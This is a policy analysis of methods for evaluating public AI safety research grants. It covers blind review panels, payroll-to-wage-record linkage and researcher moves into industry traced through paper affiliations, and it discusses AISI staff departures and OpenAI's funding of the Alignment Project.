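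Reviewers should score the work before they see citation counts, h-indices or the authors' employers, so that these are less likely to influence the scores. One reviewer could come from the team's own discipline, and the other could be someone who builds or tests AI systems. A mathematician, for example, is more likely to recognise a difficult proof. Both reviewers would need permission to read confidential results like AISI's.

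In the Italian assessment, researchers chose their best papers to submit. A safety panel could let each team pick two results and then pick a third itself at random, to get a better idea of the team's ordinary work. The panel should also keep the paperwork short. Traag and Waltman cite an estimate that the 2014 REF cost £246 million, including £212 million that universities spent preparing their submissions.

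Assigning two reviewers to each of NSF's 11 projects would mean 22 reviews. The panel should publish both reviewers' scores, because a small difference between projects may only reflect who reviewed them. In Italy, two people scoring the same paper typically differed by about 3 points out of 30, so a project with 22 points on that scale is not clearly better than one with 20.

To judge the programme as well as the projects, the panel could also read later work by applicants who narrowly missed a grant. An assistant would mix it with the funded work and remove the acknowledgements, so that the panel could not easily tell them apart. If both groups scored similarly, the programme may have picked good researchers without changing what they achieved, or the rejected applicants may have found money elsewhere.

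## Payroll and earnings records: following the people a grant pays

Research grants mostly pay for people, many of whom never write a paper. A technician who keeps a robot running won't appear in a citation count, and a panel reading the project's papers may not know she exists. But she does appear in her university's payroll records, and her next employer usually has to report her wages to the state. An evaluator who joins the two sets of records can see where she went and what she earned.

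In *Building better intelligence about investments in artificial intelligence*, Lane, Owen-Smith and Weinberg (2024) proposed using these records to measure how public spending on AI research affects the economy. All three helped build the system they recommend, so they are not independent judges of it.

### How the records fit together

For their project, Industries of Ideas, the team first has to decide who counts as an AI researcher. They start with people because the topics and vocabulary of AI change faster than the group of people who study it. Owen-Smith explains in *Will the real AI researcher please stand up?* that the team found 94,235 people who had written at least one paper presented at prominent AI conferences since 2010. The team then used a statistical model based on co-authorship to identify more. Someone whose co-authors were mostly known AI researchers was likely to be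 labeled one too. This added 154,096 people, for a total of 248,331.

Owen-Smith says the model is weaker at finding people who apply AI to other subjects, especially in biomedicine. The model could also miss some safety researchers. A later version of his paper, in the collection *New Approaches to Characterize Industries* (Orrell, 2025), names 21 conferences, none of them devoted to safety. An engineer who proves that a power grid controller cannot fail might publish only at conferences in her own field, and the model would then find her only through her co-authors.

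Next, the team looks up the researchers' federal grants and everyone those grants paid, using UMETRICS, a dataset run by the Institute for Research on Innovation and Science (IRIS) at the University of Michigan. According to Lane and colleagues, UMETRICS covers more than 535,000 grants and 864,000 employees on more than 80 campuses, which together receive about 41% of the US government's research spending at universities. The records include job titles and the share of each person's time that the university charged to a grant.

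The last step is to find the same people in state wage records, which employers file for unemployment insurance. Universities file them too, so a person can appear before and after she changes jobs. Suppose a grant paid a doctoral student in Ohio for half her time over two years. If a local manufacturer later hired her, the wage records would show who employed her and how much she earned. The project would then treat the manufacturer as an "AI-active employer". *Why States Need Better Local Labor Market Information for an AI Economy* (Cunningham, 2026) uses this term for companies that hire people trained on such grants. The reasoning is that these people are expensive to hire, so a company that hires them probably has a serious interest in AI.

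### Who is on the payroll

Lane and colleagues found 3,143 principal investigators (the researchers in charge of grants) who held NSF grants, appeared in UMETRICS and had presented at major AI conferences. Their grants had paid more than 46,000 other people, or about 15 per investigator. About 30,000 were students and trainees, and the rest were research staff and faculty collaborators.

The average of 15 people is per investigator, not per grant. IRIS's *Industries of Ideas Project Slides* (2024) count 35,127 NSF awards among 7,894 AI investigators nationally, or more than four each. A typical grant may therefore have paid fewer than 15 people, although the same person can be on several grants. The project also chooses grants by investigator rather than by topic, so some of the 46,000 people may have worked on research that had little to do with AI.

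Many of these people may also have worked on the grants only briefly. *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* (Sattari, Bae and colleagues, 2022), a study of biomedical research, found that the average laboratory had 9.3 people on its grants in a given year but only 1.9 full-time equivalents. In a headcount, an undergraduate who labelled images for a month counts the same as a doctoral student who spent the whole year on the project. UMETRICS allows evaluators to correct for this by weighting people by the time the grant paid for.

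### Where doctoral graduates went

The method builds on *Wrapping it up in a person* (Zolas, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2015), which linked the payrolls of eight large Midwestern universities to US Census Bureau data. It followed 3,197 graduate students who had been paid from research grants, received doctorates between 2009 and 2011, and later worked for a different employer. The students came from all subjects, not just computing.

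| Employer in the year after leaving | Doctoral graduates | US workforce |
|---|---|---|
| University or other academic body | 57.1% | 10.7% |
| Company that does research and development | 17.0% | 10.8% |
| Company that does not | 21.7% | 75.0% |
| Government | 4.1% | 3.5% |

Graduates who went into industry tended to join large, well-paying workplaces, often in engineering, computing or pharmaceuticals. Those with degrees in mathematics or computer science earned almost $90,000 a year on average.

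Zolas and colleagues call their results descriptive rather than causal. The US workforce is a poor comparison group because most workers don't have doctorates. Similar doctoral students with other funding would be a fairer one. The percentages also leave out graduates who moved abroad, because the study could include only those with a later job in US records.

### How funding affects trainees and staff

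Sattari and colleagues tried to get closer to measuring the causal effect of funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research. They studied 10,202 laboratories and counted every paper by anyone paid from a laboratory's grants, including papers on unrelated projects and papers written after the person had left.

Good laboratories attract more money, so a simple comparison would confuse the effect of funding with the quality of the laboratory. The study instead asked whether the same laboratory published more after its funding rose. In simplified form, its model is:

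papers in year *t* = laboratory's usual level + Σ *b*ₙ × funding in year *t* + *n* + other factors

Here *n* runs from −3 to 3, so the model includes funding from three years before the papers to three years after. It also includes the calendar year and the investigator's experience. Future funding serves as a check, since money that has not arrived should not produce papers. If future funding strongly predicted current papers, NIH would probably be rewarding laboratories that were already improving. The relationship was weak, which supports the view that funding leads to more papers, although Sattari and colleagues say they can't rule out other explanations without something closer to a random experiment.

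Each additional $100,000 led to about 0.8 more papers by people on the payroll, but only about 0.12 more that acknowledged the grant. An evaluator who relied on acknowledgements would have missed about 85% of the increase. More than half the effect came in the third year after the funding. The average citation score of the papers hardly changed, so the money seems to have funded more research of about the same quality.

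The estimates by job are less certain, but they suggest that $100,000 raised publications by about 3% to 4% among graduate students and staff, and by 1.2% among faculty. The timing of an evaluation matters especially for students. They published about 60% of their papers in the data after their last payment from the laboratory, and an evaluation at the end of a grant would count few of these.

If safety grants work similarly, much of their effect may come from later work by people who were students at the time, though that work might not be about safety.

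### Do AI grants affect 36 million workers?

Lane and colleagues estimate that AI science investments affect 36 million American workers. They call this figure preliminary and say it is probably a considerable undercount.

The IRIS slides show how the team calculated its employee total. They counted AI authors who worked for companies, grouped them by industry, and kept every industry with more than one such author per 10,000 employees. They then added up all the employees in those industries. If an industry had a million employees and 101 of them were AI authors, all one million would count.

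The number therefore counts everyone who works in industries that employ AI researchers, whether or not grants have influenced them. In *The Role of WLMI and Research Entities*, Lane lists the sources as publication data from Elsevier and a federal census of jobs and wages, neither of which shows who paid for a person's training. A Google researcher who trained in France without American funding would still help her industry reach the threshold.

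Lane's list of industries is broad enough to include workers, such as copy-shop assistants, who may have no connection with AI research except an industry code. Copy shops fall under "other business service centers", where the most prominent employer of AI authors is the consulting firm Accenture. Television broadcasting is also on the list, because of Disney.

The team also tried a stricter threshold of more than 100 AI authors per 10,000 employees, which gave about 411,000 workers. The broad estimate is almost 90 times as large, so the estimate depends heavily on the threshold. Even the smaller figure includes everyone who works in the selected industries, including accountants and cleaners.

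Lane and colleagues had good reason to want a broader estimate. When Texas used a new federal industry code for AI in February 2024, it found only 298 firms with 1,021 workers statewide. This almost certainly misses most people who use AI research at work, since many of them are in banks, hospitals and factories. But the way to correct a narrow estimate is to follow individuals from grants to jobs, as the rest of the method does, and Lane and colleagues left out that step when they produced the 36 million figure.

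### The Ohio pilot

NSF paid for a three-year, $4.5 million pilot of the full method in Ohio, covering research on AI and electric vehicles. The pilot began in 2023. IRIS has shown its advisers a trial version of an online dashboard with the first measures from Ohio's wage records. Lane planned to report employment, hiring, staff turnover and the spread of earnings at businesses that hire people trained in the two fields.

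Few results have been published so far. IRIS's *Expanding the Industries of Ideas* includes a diagram of people's moves from AI grants into selected industries in Ohio between 2010 and 2024. The largest flow is from engineering and applications research into manufacturing, and another large flow is from fundamental research into professional, scientific and technical services. The published description doesn't give the number of people who moved. The Institute for Social Research's *Expanding the Industries of Ideas* says the pilot developed jobs and earnings data for the state, but no earnings figures appear to be public yet.

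The National Science Foundation (NSF) has nevertheless decided to expand the project. Its award record lists $10,024,230 for July 2025 to June 2028, almost as much as the $10.9 million NSF announced for its 11 safety projects. The plan is to add education and skills data and then bring in eight to ten more states. Cunningham, who works on the project, wrote in June 2026 that Ohio, New Jersey and Arkansas were piloting the measures.

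The project concentrates on jobs because of its purpose. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the National Academies must review, among other things, whether certain federal technology investments have created jobs. A state governor also has good reason to want this information, but neither the governor nor the Academies need to know whether the new jobs make AI safer.

### Higher pay as a return on research

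Lane and colleagues suggest comparing the pay of people with AI research experience to that of others in the same sector. They say the difference could be seen as a "return" on the original grant, possibly much larger than the return from any one published discovery.

Earnings are a reasonable measure of a training programme, because employers who pay more for someone probably value what she can do. But some of the difference in pay would exist without the grant, because professors tend to hire able students who would have earned good salaries anyway. Earnings also depend on the job market. If AI companies suddenly compete for staff, the apparent return on a ten-year-old grant will rise even though the research hasn't changed.

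Early salaries can be misleading too. In the 2015 study, biology graduates earned an average of only $36,000 in their first year, perhaps because many took temporary research posts at universities. An evaluator who relied on that year's wages would count further scientific training as a failure.

The larger problem is that a salary reflects what the work is worth to the employer, while much of the benefit of safety work goes to the public. A company may pay safety staff well to protect its reputation or meet legal requirements, but there is no reason to expect their pay to match the work's public value.

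### An example with 165 people

Suppose a government funds 11 safety projects, the same number as NSF funded, and each project pays 15 people, the average per investigator. If nobody works on two projects, the grants pay 165 people. After the grants end, 60 of them join companies, where 45 do capability work and 15 do safety work.

A placement measure would count all 60 people, 45 in capability research and 15 in safety, while a measure of safety jobs in companies would count only the 15. If comparable workers in the same industries earn $120,000, capability researchers $220,000 and safety researchers $180,000, the capability group earns an extra $4.5 million a year (45 × $100,000) and the safety group an extra $0.9 million (15 × $60,000). On a wage measure, capability work would account for five-sixths of the "return" on a safety programme.

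Now suppose that ten of the 45 had chosen safety jobs instead.

| Measure | 45 capability, 15 safety | 35 capability, 25 safety |
|---|---|---|
| People who joined companies | 60 | 60 |
| People in company safety jobs | 15 | 25 |
| Total extra pay per year | $5.4 million | $5.0 million |

The programme has sent two-thirds more people into safety, but the placement measure is unchanged and the wage measure has fallen. These salaries are invented, and some companies may pay both groups equally. In that case the total would be $6 million in both columns, and the wage measure would stay the same instead of falling.

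The other 105 people add nothing to any row of the table. They might be professors, civil servants, students who have not yet graduated or people the evaluator could not find. If eight of them had joined AISI or safety teams at universities, the programme would have supplied 23 safety researchers rather than 15. More than half of the doctoral graduates in the 2015 study stayed in academia, so counting only company jobs could leave out much of what a programme achieved.

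### What the records leave out

An evaluator can't tell from wage records alone whether someone works on AI safety, because the records show her employer and earnings but not what work she does. Two former students at the same AI company might earn identical salaries while one trains models and the other looks for ways to prevent unwanted behavior in them. The Industries of Ideas team plans to add data from job advertisements, but these describe the jobs a company wants to fill and can't show what a particular employee does.

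Public profiles can help show where people work and what they do. *Making strides in doctoral-level career outcomes reporting*, a review of ways to track graduates, describes a University of Toronto project that searched the web for 10,886 people who had finished doctorates between 2000 and 2015. It found about 85% of them without contacting anyone, and recorded their type of job as well as their employer. At the same success rate, a search for 165 people would miss about 25, which is more than the 15 in company safety jobs. Profiles can also be out of date or flattering. Josh Hawley of Ohio State University, who works on the Industries of Ideas project, warned at a workshop summarised in the Orrell collection that LinkedIn data are not always reliable for tracking the workforce.

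A state's wage records also miss people who take jobs in other states. Only 22% of the graduates in the 2015 study took jobs in the state where they had studied, and of those who left, 19% went to California. Zolas and colleagues could follow them because they had national data. A system that used only Ohio's wage records would lose track of most of Ohio's graduates, including almost anyone who joined a leading AI company in San Francisco. Adding eight to ten states will help, but how much depends on which ones join.

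Even a national system would miss people who move abroad. A student who trained on an American safety grant and joined AISI in London would disappear from the records, though she might be one of the programme's best results. If she kept publishing, the affiliations on her papers could reveal the move. State wage records also normally exclude federal employees and the self-employed, so they would miss someone who tested models for a federal agency or worked as an independent safety consultant. Other countries have similar gaps. *Postdoctoral employment and future non-academic career prospects* uses German social security records, which cover the whole country but only about 80% of its workforce.

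None of these records shows what these people would have done without the grant. Here too, applicants who narrowly missed funding could serve as a comparison, since many of their laboratories will have other grants and so appear in UMETRICS. Suppose 10 of 165 people from these laboratories took company safety jobs, compared with 15 from the funded projects. The grants might account for the extra five, but with groups this small, a gap of that size would often arise by chance.

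### Privacy and gaming

Linking people's payroll records to their later earnings reveals a lot about them, and Lane and colleagues call privacy protection critical. In the 2015 study, the Census Bureau matched people's records using anonymous codes, the law limited the data to statistical use, and reviewers checked every result to make sure it identified nobody.

These protections make small programmes especially hard to evaluate. If the 15 safety researchers in the example worked at six companies, some companies would have only one or two of them, and a table of average pay by company could reveal an individual's salary. The evaluator would have to combine the companies or publish no earnings. Anonymous codes also prevent her from looking people up online to see what their jobs involve. She could have someone classify the jobs before the names are removed. She could also ask former staff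 for permission to contact them, but some would refuse or not reply.

Lane and colleagues also warn that people could game the new measures, and that focusing on economic effects could distort how science is organised. They respond that economic outcomes may be harder to game than publication counts, and that current arrangements are clearly inadequate.

The reply is plausible about faking. A false job would require an employer to pay wages and report them to the state, whereas two professors can agree to cite each other for free. Changing who gets counted is much easier. A professor could put a student who already had a job offer on the grant for her last month, and her whole salary from that job would then appear among the programme's results. Weighting people by the time the grant paid for would reduce the reward for this. Lane and colleagues offer no evidence on how much gaming to expect.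 If the funder wanted safety, salaries are the wrong measure even when nobody can fake them.

### Has anyone followed the people on safety grants?

No published study appears to have applied the method to safety grants. The closest category is "Privacy, Trust & Security" in the Ohio diagram, which probably includes some safety research along with much other work. Owen-Smith suggests it may be useful to identify researchers who work on the ethical, legal and social side of AI separately from technical researchers. The technical group would presumably still include both researchers who make neural networks more reliable and those who make them more powerful.

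An evaluator of NSF's 11 projects could look up the grant numbers in UMETRICS to find everyone the grants had paid, but only at universities that share their data with IRIS. This would avoid the most uncertain step, using a model to guess who was an AI researcher. She could then use wage records to find these people's employers, and profiles or interviews to find out who was working on safety. The grants are recent enough that some of the students may still be at university, so it would be too early to judge their careers.

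Britain would need a different source, since UMETRICS covers US universities. AISI knows whom it employs, but to follow people paid from its outside grants, it would have to ask universities for their payroll records or require grant holders to report the names and later jobs of everyone they paid. The second option would be cheaper, and grant holders could also report what each person is now working on, which wage records don't include.

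## Affiliations on papers and funding ties: moves and links between universities and companies

Wage records cover only a single state or country, and most evaluators cannot see them. Research papers are public, and almost all list their authors' employers. If a researcher's papers list her at Stanford in 2018 and at Google in 2019, she has probably changed jobs. Papers also show which universities and companies work together, but evaluators have to look elsewhere for most ties involving money or access.

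### How papers reveal a job move

Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, made what they believed was the first comprehensive count of AI researchers' moves between universities and companies. They collected 786,118 AI papers from 2000 to 2020. For each year, they treated the institution named on most of a researcher's papers as her employer, or the one listed first if there was a tie. An internship would therefore not count as a move if the intern wrote more papers at her university that year.

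They then sorted the institutions with software that looked for words in their names that suggest a university or government agency. It classed about 81% of the 10,381 institutions as non-industry. This works for Stanford and Google, but less well for the places where many safety researchers work. The method would miss a professor's move to AISI, because it puts universities and government bodies in the same group. A move to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, might look like a move to a company, because nothing in METR's name suggests a university or government agency.

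People who stop publishing are a bigger problem, because no new papers show where they work. Suppose ten students finish doctorates in AI safety. Four stay at universities and keep publishing. The other six join companies, but only two of them are allowed to publish. An evaluator relying on papers would see six people, two of them at companies, and conclude that a third had gone into industry, when the true share was 60%. Such an evaluator would also miss government staff whose findings are confidential.

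Jurowetzki and colleagues had to make this problem somewhat worse to get reliable career histories. Their data listed almost 1.17 million authors, a number they thought implausible, and only about 294,000 had more than one paper. They therefore kept only researchers whom they could observe over at least five years and who still appeared in the data in 2015 or later. A student who published for three years and then took a job at a secretive company would not be in the sample.

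| Career in the data | Researchers | Share | Papers per year | Average citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University or other non-industry only | 54,113 | 89% | 0.96 | 1.33 |
| Company only | 1,837 | 3% | 0.79 | 2.78 |
| Moved from the first group to a company | 4,751 | 8% | 1.18 | 4.23 |

The 8% includes everyone who moved to a company at any point in up to 21 years, including those who soon returned to a university, so it is not a yearly rate. Researchers also moved from companies to universities, but fewer than went the other way. Moves to companies were most common at prestigious institutions. At the five ranked highest for natural science, 25% of job moves were into industry.

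### Who leaves for a company?

Jurowetzki and colleagues used survival analysis to find out what predicts a move from a university to a company. For each year that a researcher is still at a university, the model estimates her chance of leaving for a company and how much each of her characteristics multiplies that chance. Most of the characteristics come from the year before, so the move can't affect them. The coefficients in the fullest version of the model convert to the following percentages.

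| Characteristic | Change in the yearly chance of moving |
|---|---|
| Top instead of bottom of that year's citation ranking | +78% |
| Twice as many citations over her career | +31% |
| Male instead of female | +20% |
| At least one paper on deep learning | +19% |
| One more paper, after sharing credit among authors | −5% |

Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, needs the data and computers that companies have. According to the study, researchers in this field had a "much higher" chance of moving. Their chance was about 76% higher when the model left out citation measures and 19% higher when it included them, so most of the difference seems to come from deep learning researchers being more highly cited.

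The estimate for seniority is hard to believe. Taken literally, it means that one more year since a researcher's first paper divides her chance of moving by more than 600,000. This is probably because the model already measures time in years of career, which makes a separate effect of seniority hard to estimate. The general finding that people tend to move early in their careers is still plausible.

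Companies appear to have picked researchers with a few influential papers over those with many minor ones. If so, a safety funder that chose people by citations would be choosing those companies were most likely to hire.

### Comparing movers with people who stayed

The study also examined how researchers' citations changed after they moved. Citations tend to change over a career anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. Difference-in-differences accounts for this by subtracting the change among similar people who did not move.

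Jurowetzki and colleagues paired each mover with a researcher who stayed in academia. The two had the same main field and gender, similar average numbers of papers and citations per year, and the same number of years in the data. Since the stayer had no moving date, the study used the career year in which the mover moved. If that was year six, the study compared both researchers before and after year six.

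If the mover rises from the 60th percentile for citations to the 70th, while his partner rises from the 60th to the 62nd, the estimated effect of moving is 10 − 2 = 8 percentile points. The study found an initial gain of this size. The gain then shrank by about 0.7 points a year, and at that rate would disappear after roughly 11 years (8 ÷ 0.7).

The method measures the effect of the move only if both researchers would otherwise have followed similar paths. This is doubtful if companies recruit people whose careers are already advancing quickly. Pairing researchers on average citations doesn't solve the problem, because two researchers can have the same average while one is rising quickly and the other is slowing down. The study also doesn't specify whether the averages exclude years after the move. If they include those years, the pairing would have removed part of the effect the study was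 meant to measure.

Jurowetzki and colleagues interpret the later decline as a sign that companies were privatising knowledge that would have been public if these people had stayed. That may be right, but people could also lose citations because they moved into management or grew tired of research. A safety researcher's citations might also fall because she stopped writing papers and started fixing a company's safeguards.

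### What newer studies add

These results are dated, since the data end two years before ChatGPT's release. A follow-up, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, uses a newer database and again finds that young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions are the most likely to leave for companies. Their later research tends to be less novel and have less impact.

Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a 2025 paper, apparently the same study, reporting that researchers who were about five years into their careers and among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This ratio does not show how many people left. For example, if the veterans' chance of moving was 1 in 10,000, the younger researchers' chance would be only 1%.

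The best recent evidence on whether moving changes a researcher's work is about moves between universities. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (Yan and Ni, 2026) followed 11,535 American professors in all subjects who changed universities between 2011 and 2020. It identified moves from lists of university staff instead of papers, so professors who stopped publishing stayed in the data, but any who joined a company would drop out.

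Yan and Ni fitted a straight line to each professor's output before a move and compared her later output with that trend. Later output stayed within about 5% of the prediction, even for professors who moved to more prestigious universities. The clearest change was that the share of their collaborators who were new co-authors rose by about two percentage points. This fits Bozeman and colleagues' view that a researcher carries her capacity with her.

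Many of the professors in Yan and Ni's study were already publishing more each year before they moved to another university. When Yan and Ni didn't account for that trend, movers seemed to gain 1.2 to 1.8 papers a year relative to other professors. The apparent gain vanished when they compared movers with colleagues of the same rank in the same department who had earned their doctorates at about the same time. This casts some doubt on the gain that Jurowetzki and colleagues found. However, a company could still change a researcher's work more than another university would, because it offers more computing power and may not let her publish.

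Nobody seems to have similarly counted safety researchers, so the evidence consists of individual cases. The Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* describes two people who left safety jobs at Google DeepMind in 2026. One of them, Josh Engels, joined METR after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Studies of movement from universities to companies would miss his move. Reporters are also more likely to notice a dramatic resignation than a quiet job change.

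### People who came to AISI and people who left

AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who once worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It doesn't say how many came from each place or how many have left, so only the moves of its better-known staff are easy to trace.

| Person | Earlier employer | Role at AISI | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
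| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Chief scientist | Resolution, a new non-profit |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | Chief technology officer | AISI's vice-chair; part-time fellow at Stanford |
| Adam Beaumont | GCHQ, the UK signals intelligence agency | Interim director | GCHQ |

All three had left these roles by the end of September 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August that Henry de Zoete, a government adviser and technology founder, had become director. Beaumont had himself taken over from Oliver Ilott, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Leung stepped back from full-time work because of personal circumstances but will keep advising the government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

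Irving's case is the most informative because he moved in both directions. He led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before taking his first government job, at AISI, in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he argued that coordination on AI was important and under-resourced. About two years after joining, he announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he would return to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons, start a non-profit for alignment research, and remain an adviser to AISI.

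The non-profit is Resolution, first called Sequent. Irving founded it with two members of AISI's Alignment Team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, and four people from Timaeus, another non-profit. More researchers from the Alignment Team have joined or plan to. Resolution will have a large office in Berkeley, California, with others working remotely from places including London. It hopes to employ the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

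AISI therefore lost part of a team, not just one scientist. Companies have also recruited groups from universities. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* traces the shift of AI research towards big technology firms to a professor who sold his start-up to Google and moved there with two of his graduate students. A count of departures doesn't show that people who already work well together may be worth more as a group than as individuals.

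*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that Resolution secured $108 million in July, plus $52 million that depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. Coefficient Giving is a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes the funder's chief executive, who calls it their largest grant yet for technical AI safety. The full sum is roughly £120 million, nearly twice what the UK government planned to spend on AISI in 2025/26. The announcement does not say how many years the money has to last.

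### A loss to AISI or a gain to the field?

The departures are clearly a loss for AISI. Irving had worked with most of its research teams and sat in on discussions with experts in law and policy, so he knew things about how government works that a new scientist would take time to learn. AISI still has its tools and access to models. It can also still ask Irving for advice, but he now has a full-time job in California, and occasional advice is a poor substitute for having him work there in person.

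For safety research generally, the answer depends on what Irving and his colleagues would otherwise have done. Irving was leaving London anyway. If he would otherwise have joined an AI company in the Bay Area, his move to a well-funded non-profit may be better for the public. Resolution intends to publish openly by default, after checking whether a finding could be misused, while AISI has to keep some of its work confidential. The British government, however, no longer has priority for these researchers' time.

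Resolution will add less to safety research than its eventual size suggests. Suppose it reaches 60 people, of whom 35 come from other safety organisations, 15 from safety teams at AI companies and 10 from outside the field. Only those 10 would be new to safety research, though the other 50 might achieve more with better funding. The gain could also be larger than 10, because AISI and the other employers will try to fill the empty posts, and may hire mathematicians and engineers who had never worked on safety.

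There may not be enough suitable newcomers. Resolution concedes that the field is short of experienced researchers who could help found organisations, and that its own recruitment could worsen the shortage. It doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring. If the most experienced researchers concentrate in one place and don't train beginners there, other organisations will have to do more training with fewer people.

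In an interview that Reed summarises in *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving says that alignment researchers at AI companies should move to governments or independent non-profits, because each additional researcher at a company now adds less. He has made such a move twice, so he is not neutral, but an evaluator could examine his reason. In *Reflections on AISI* he says he was wrong to once assume that most worthwhile safety research had to happen inside companies. He still thinks that some research is easiest there, such as work that needs full access to the internals of the most advanced models.

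To measure what such departures do to AISI, a government could record how long his post stayed empty and which projects stopped. To measure their wider effect, it could also record what the people who left were working on a few years later, including whether any had gone back to capability work.

### What joint papers show

Universities and government bodies can also work with company researchers without hiring them. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compares AI conference papers by teams of academics, teams of company researchers, and mixed teams. Its data run from 1995 to 2020, so they too mostly cover the field before chatbots.

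Joint university-company teams were the most likely to write a paper among the 10% most cited for its year. But these teams were also larger and their members had stronger records, and both are associated with more citations. To account for this, Liang and colleagues predicted each paper's citations after three years using team type, team size, members' h-indices, year and subfield. Joint papers had roughly 60% more citations than purely academic ones before these adjustments and roughly 40% more after them. Their lead over company-only papers shrank from about 25% to about 15%.

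The study states at one point that the advantage of joint teams "goes away" after such adjustments, but its estimates show that the advantage only shrinks. Collaboration may not cause the remaining advantage, since companies may choose to work with academics whose projects already look promising.

Joint papers did less well on novelty, which Liang and colleagues measured by whether a paper cited combinations of earlier work that rarely appear together. One high-scoring paper applied Bayesian statistics and neural networks to chest X-rays. After the adjustments, purely academic papers scored highest, followed by joint papers and then company papers. An unusual list of references does not guarantee an original idea, and the researchers acknowledge that their measures may not match what people ordinarily mean by novelty.

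The results also depended on whether academics or company researchers led the team. The first author of an AI paper usually does most of the work, and the last author usually supervises it. When both worked for companies, joint papers were more highly cited and more conventional, much like papers by companies alone. When both were academics, joint papers had fewer citations but more unusual combinations.

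This matters more to a public funder than the average does, because the funder may be paying for university safety research to address questions that companies neglect. A grant that produced ten joint papers, all led by company researchers, would score very well on counts of joint papers or citations, though the university might only have helped with work the company wanted anyway. Recording the first and last authors' employers would take almost no effort, because the names are already on the papers. None of this evidence is specific to safety research, and Liang and colleagues did not test whether any of the papers made AI systems less dangerous.

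### What each kind of tie provides

Co-authorship is the easiest tie to count because both sides sign the paper. Other ties may matter more and leave fewer records.

| Tie | What a public body gains | Where an evaluator could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Co-authorship | Company researchers' skills and practical knowledge | Author lists |
| Shared computing power | Experiments too large for its own machines | Acknowledgements, contracts |
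| Model access | Tests of systems that outsiders cannot otherwise study | Access agreements, some published tests |
| Joint funding | Projects that public money would not cover | Funding announcements |

Computing power is the easiest of these for a government to replace, if it is willing to pay. The AI Security Institute says it has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. It therefore depends less on companies than a university laboratory that relies on donated machines. Jurowetzki and colleagues suggest that the need for data and computers is one reason academics leave for companies, so public facilities might also help universities keep them.

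Model access is much harder to replace, because only the company that built an unreleased model can let others study it. AISI says companies also give it a privileged view of how they develop their models. Resolution expects that independent groups may need strong security before companies will share their newest systems, and gives this as one reason for building a large organisation. Small university teams could be refused access even if their research is just as good.

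AISI's hiring of senior company staff could both improve its access to companies and weaken its independence. Someone who used to work at OpenAI may know whom to ask there and what to ask about a model. She may also be slower to believe that her former colleagues have made a serious mistake, or may still own shares in the company.

### OpenAI's money in a government fund

The Alignment Project, an international fund led by AISI, shows how these considerations can conflict, because some of its money comes from OpenAI, whose models AISI tests. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026) dates the contribution, worth about £5.6 million, to 19 February. Resolution, several of whose founders worked on the Alignment Project, puts the whole fund at £30 million, so OpenAI's share is a little under a fifth.

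OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that no single organisation can ensure the safety of highly advanced AI, and that the company wants to support ideas researchers can pursue outside companies like itself. OpenAI can also benefit from this research by using the results in its own models and by being seen to fund it.

The strongest argument for accepting the money is that the fund had more good proposals than it could afford. After reviewing more than 800 applications, Irving appealed publicly for donors, saying that about 100 were very promising and that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short. OpenAI's contribution would cover 33% to 43% of that gap. The AI Security Institute eventually announced 60 successful projects. If the projects shared £30 million equally, OpenAI's part would pay for about 11 of them, the same number that NSF funded in its whole safety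 programme.

Some of those projects might have gone ahead without OpenAI if another donor had answered Irving's appeal. Without the fund, OpenAI might still have given the $7.5 million to other safety research, in which case the fund changed only which research received the money.

The arrangement has some safeguards for independence. Renaissance Philanthropy, a separate non-profit, administers OpenAI's grant. Judging by Irving's appeal, reviewers also seem to have identified many of the best proposals before there was money to fund them, which would make it harder for a donor to steer the choice. There is no sign that OpenAI influenced which projects won.

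A company could have influence without making a direct request, though. An official who hopes the company will contribute again next year might hesitate to fund research that could embarrass it, or might soften a report on its latest model. Outsiders would not notice if an applicant never submitted a proposal because she assumed it would be unwelcome.

The risk is greater when a company controls someone's salary. Jurowetzki and colleagues begin their study with the case of Timnit Gebru, a leader of Google's work on AI ethics, who lost her position in December 2020 after a dispute with managers over a paper on the risks of large language models. A university team with an Alignment Project grant faces much less risk, since OpenAI neither employs the team nor runs the fund.

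OpenAI's contribution, about a fifth of the fund's budget, is also a poor guide to how much AISI depends on the company. The government could replace that money, but if OpenAI stopped sharing its unreleased models, AISI would lose all its early tests of them and could not buy a substitute. An evaluator worried about independence should therefore examine access agreements at least as closely as donations.

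### Should ties count as success?

AISI depends on companies' cooperation for much of its work, and getting an agreement to test a model before release takes trust and skill. A new public body with no such agreements has probably achieved less than one with several. A funder can also count these agreements quickly, years before there are any outcomes to assess.

A company can sign a testing agreement because it expects the tests to be gentle. A public body that never criticised anyone would easily attract partners and so score well on any count of them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as treading a delicate path as calls for AI regulation grow louder. The more the government relies on AISI's findings to decide what companies may do, the more those companies have to gain from a friendly relationship with AISI.

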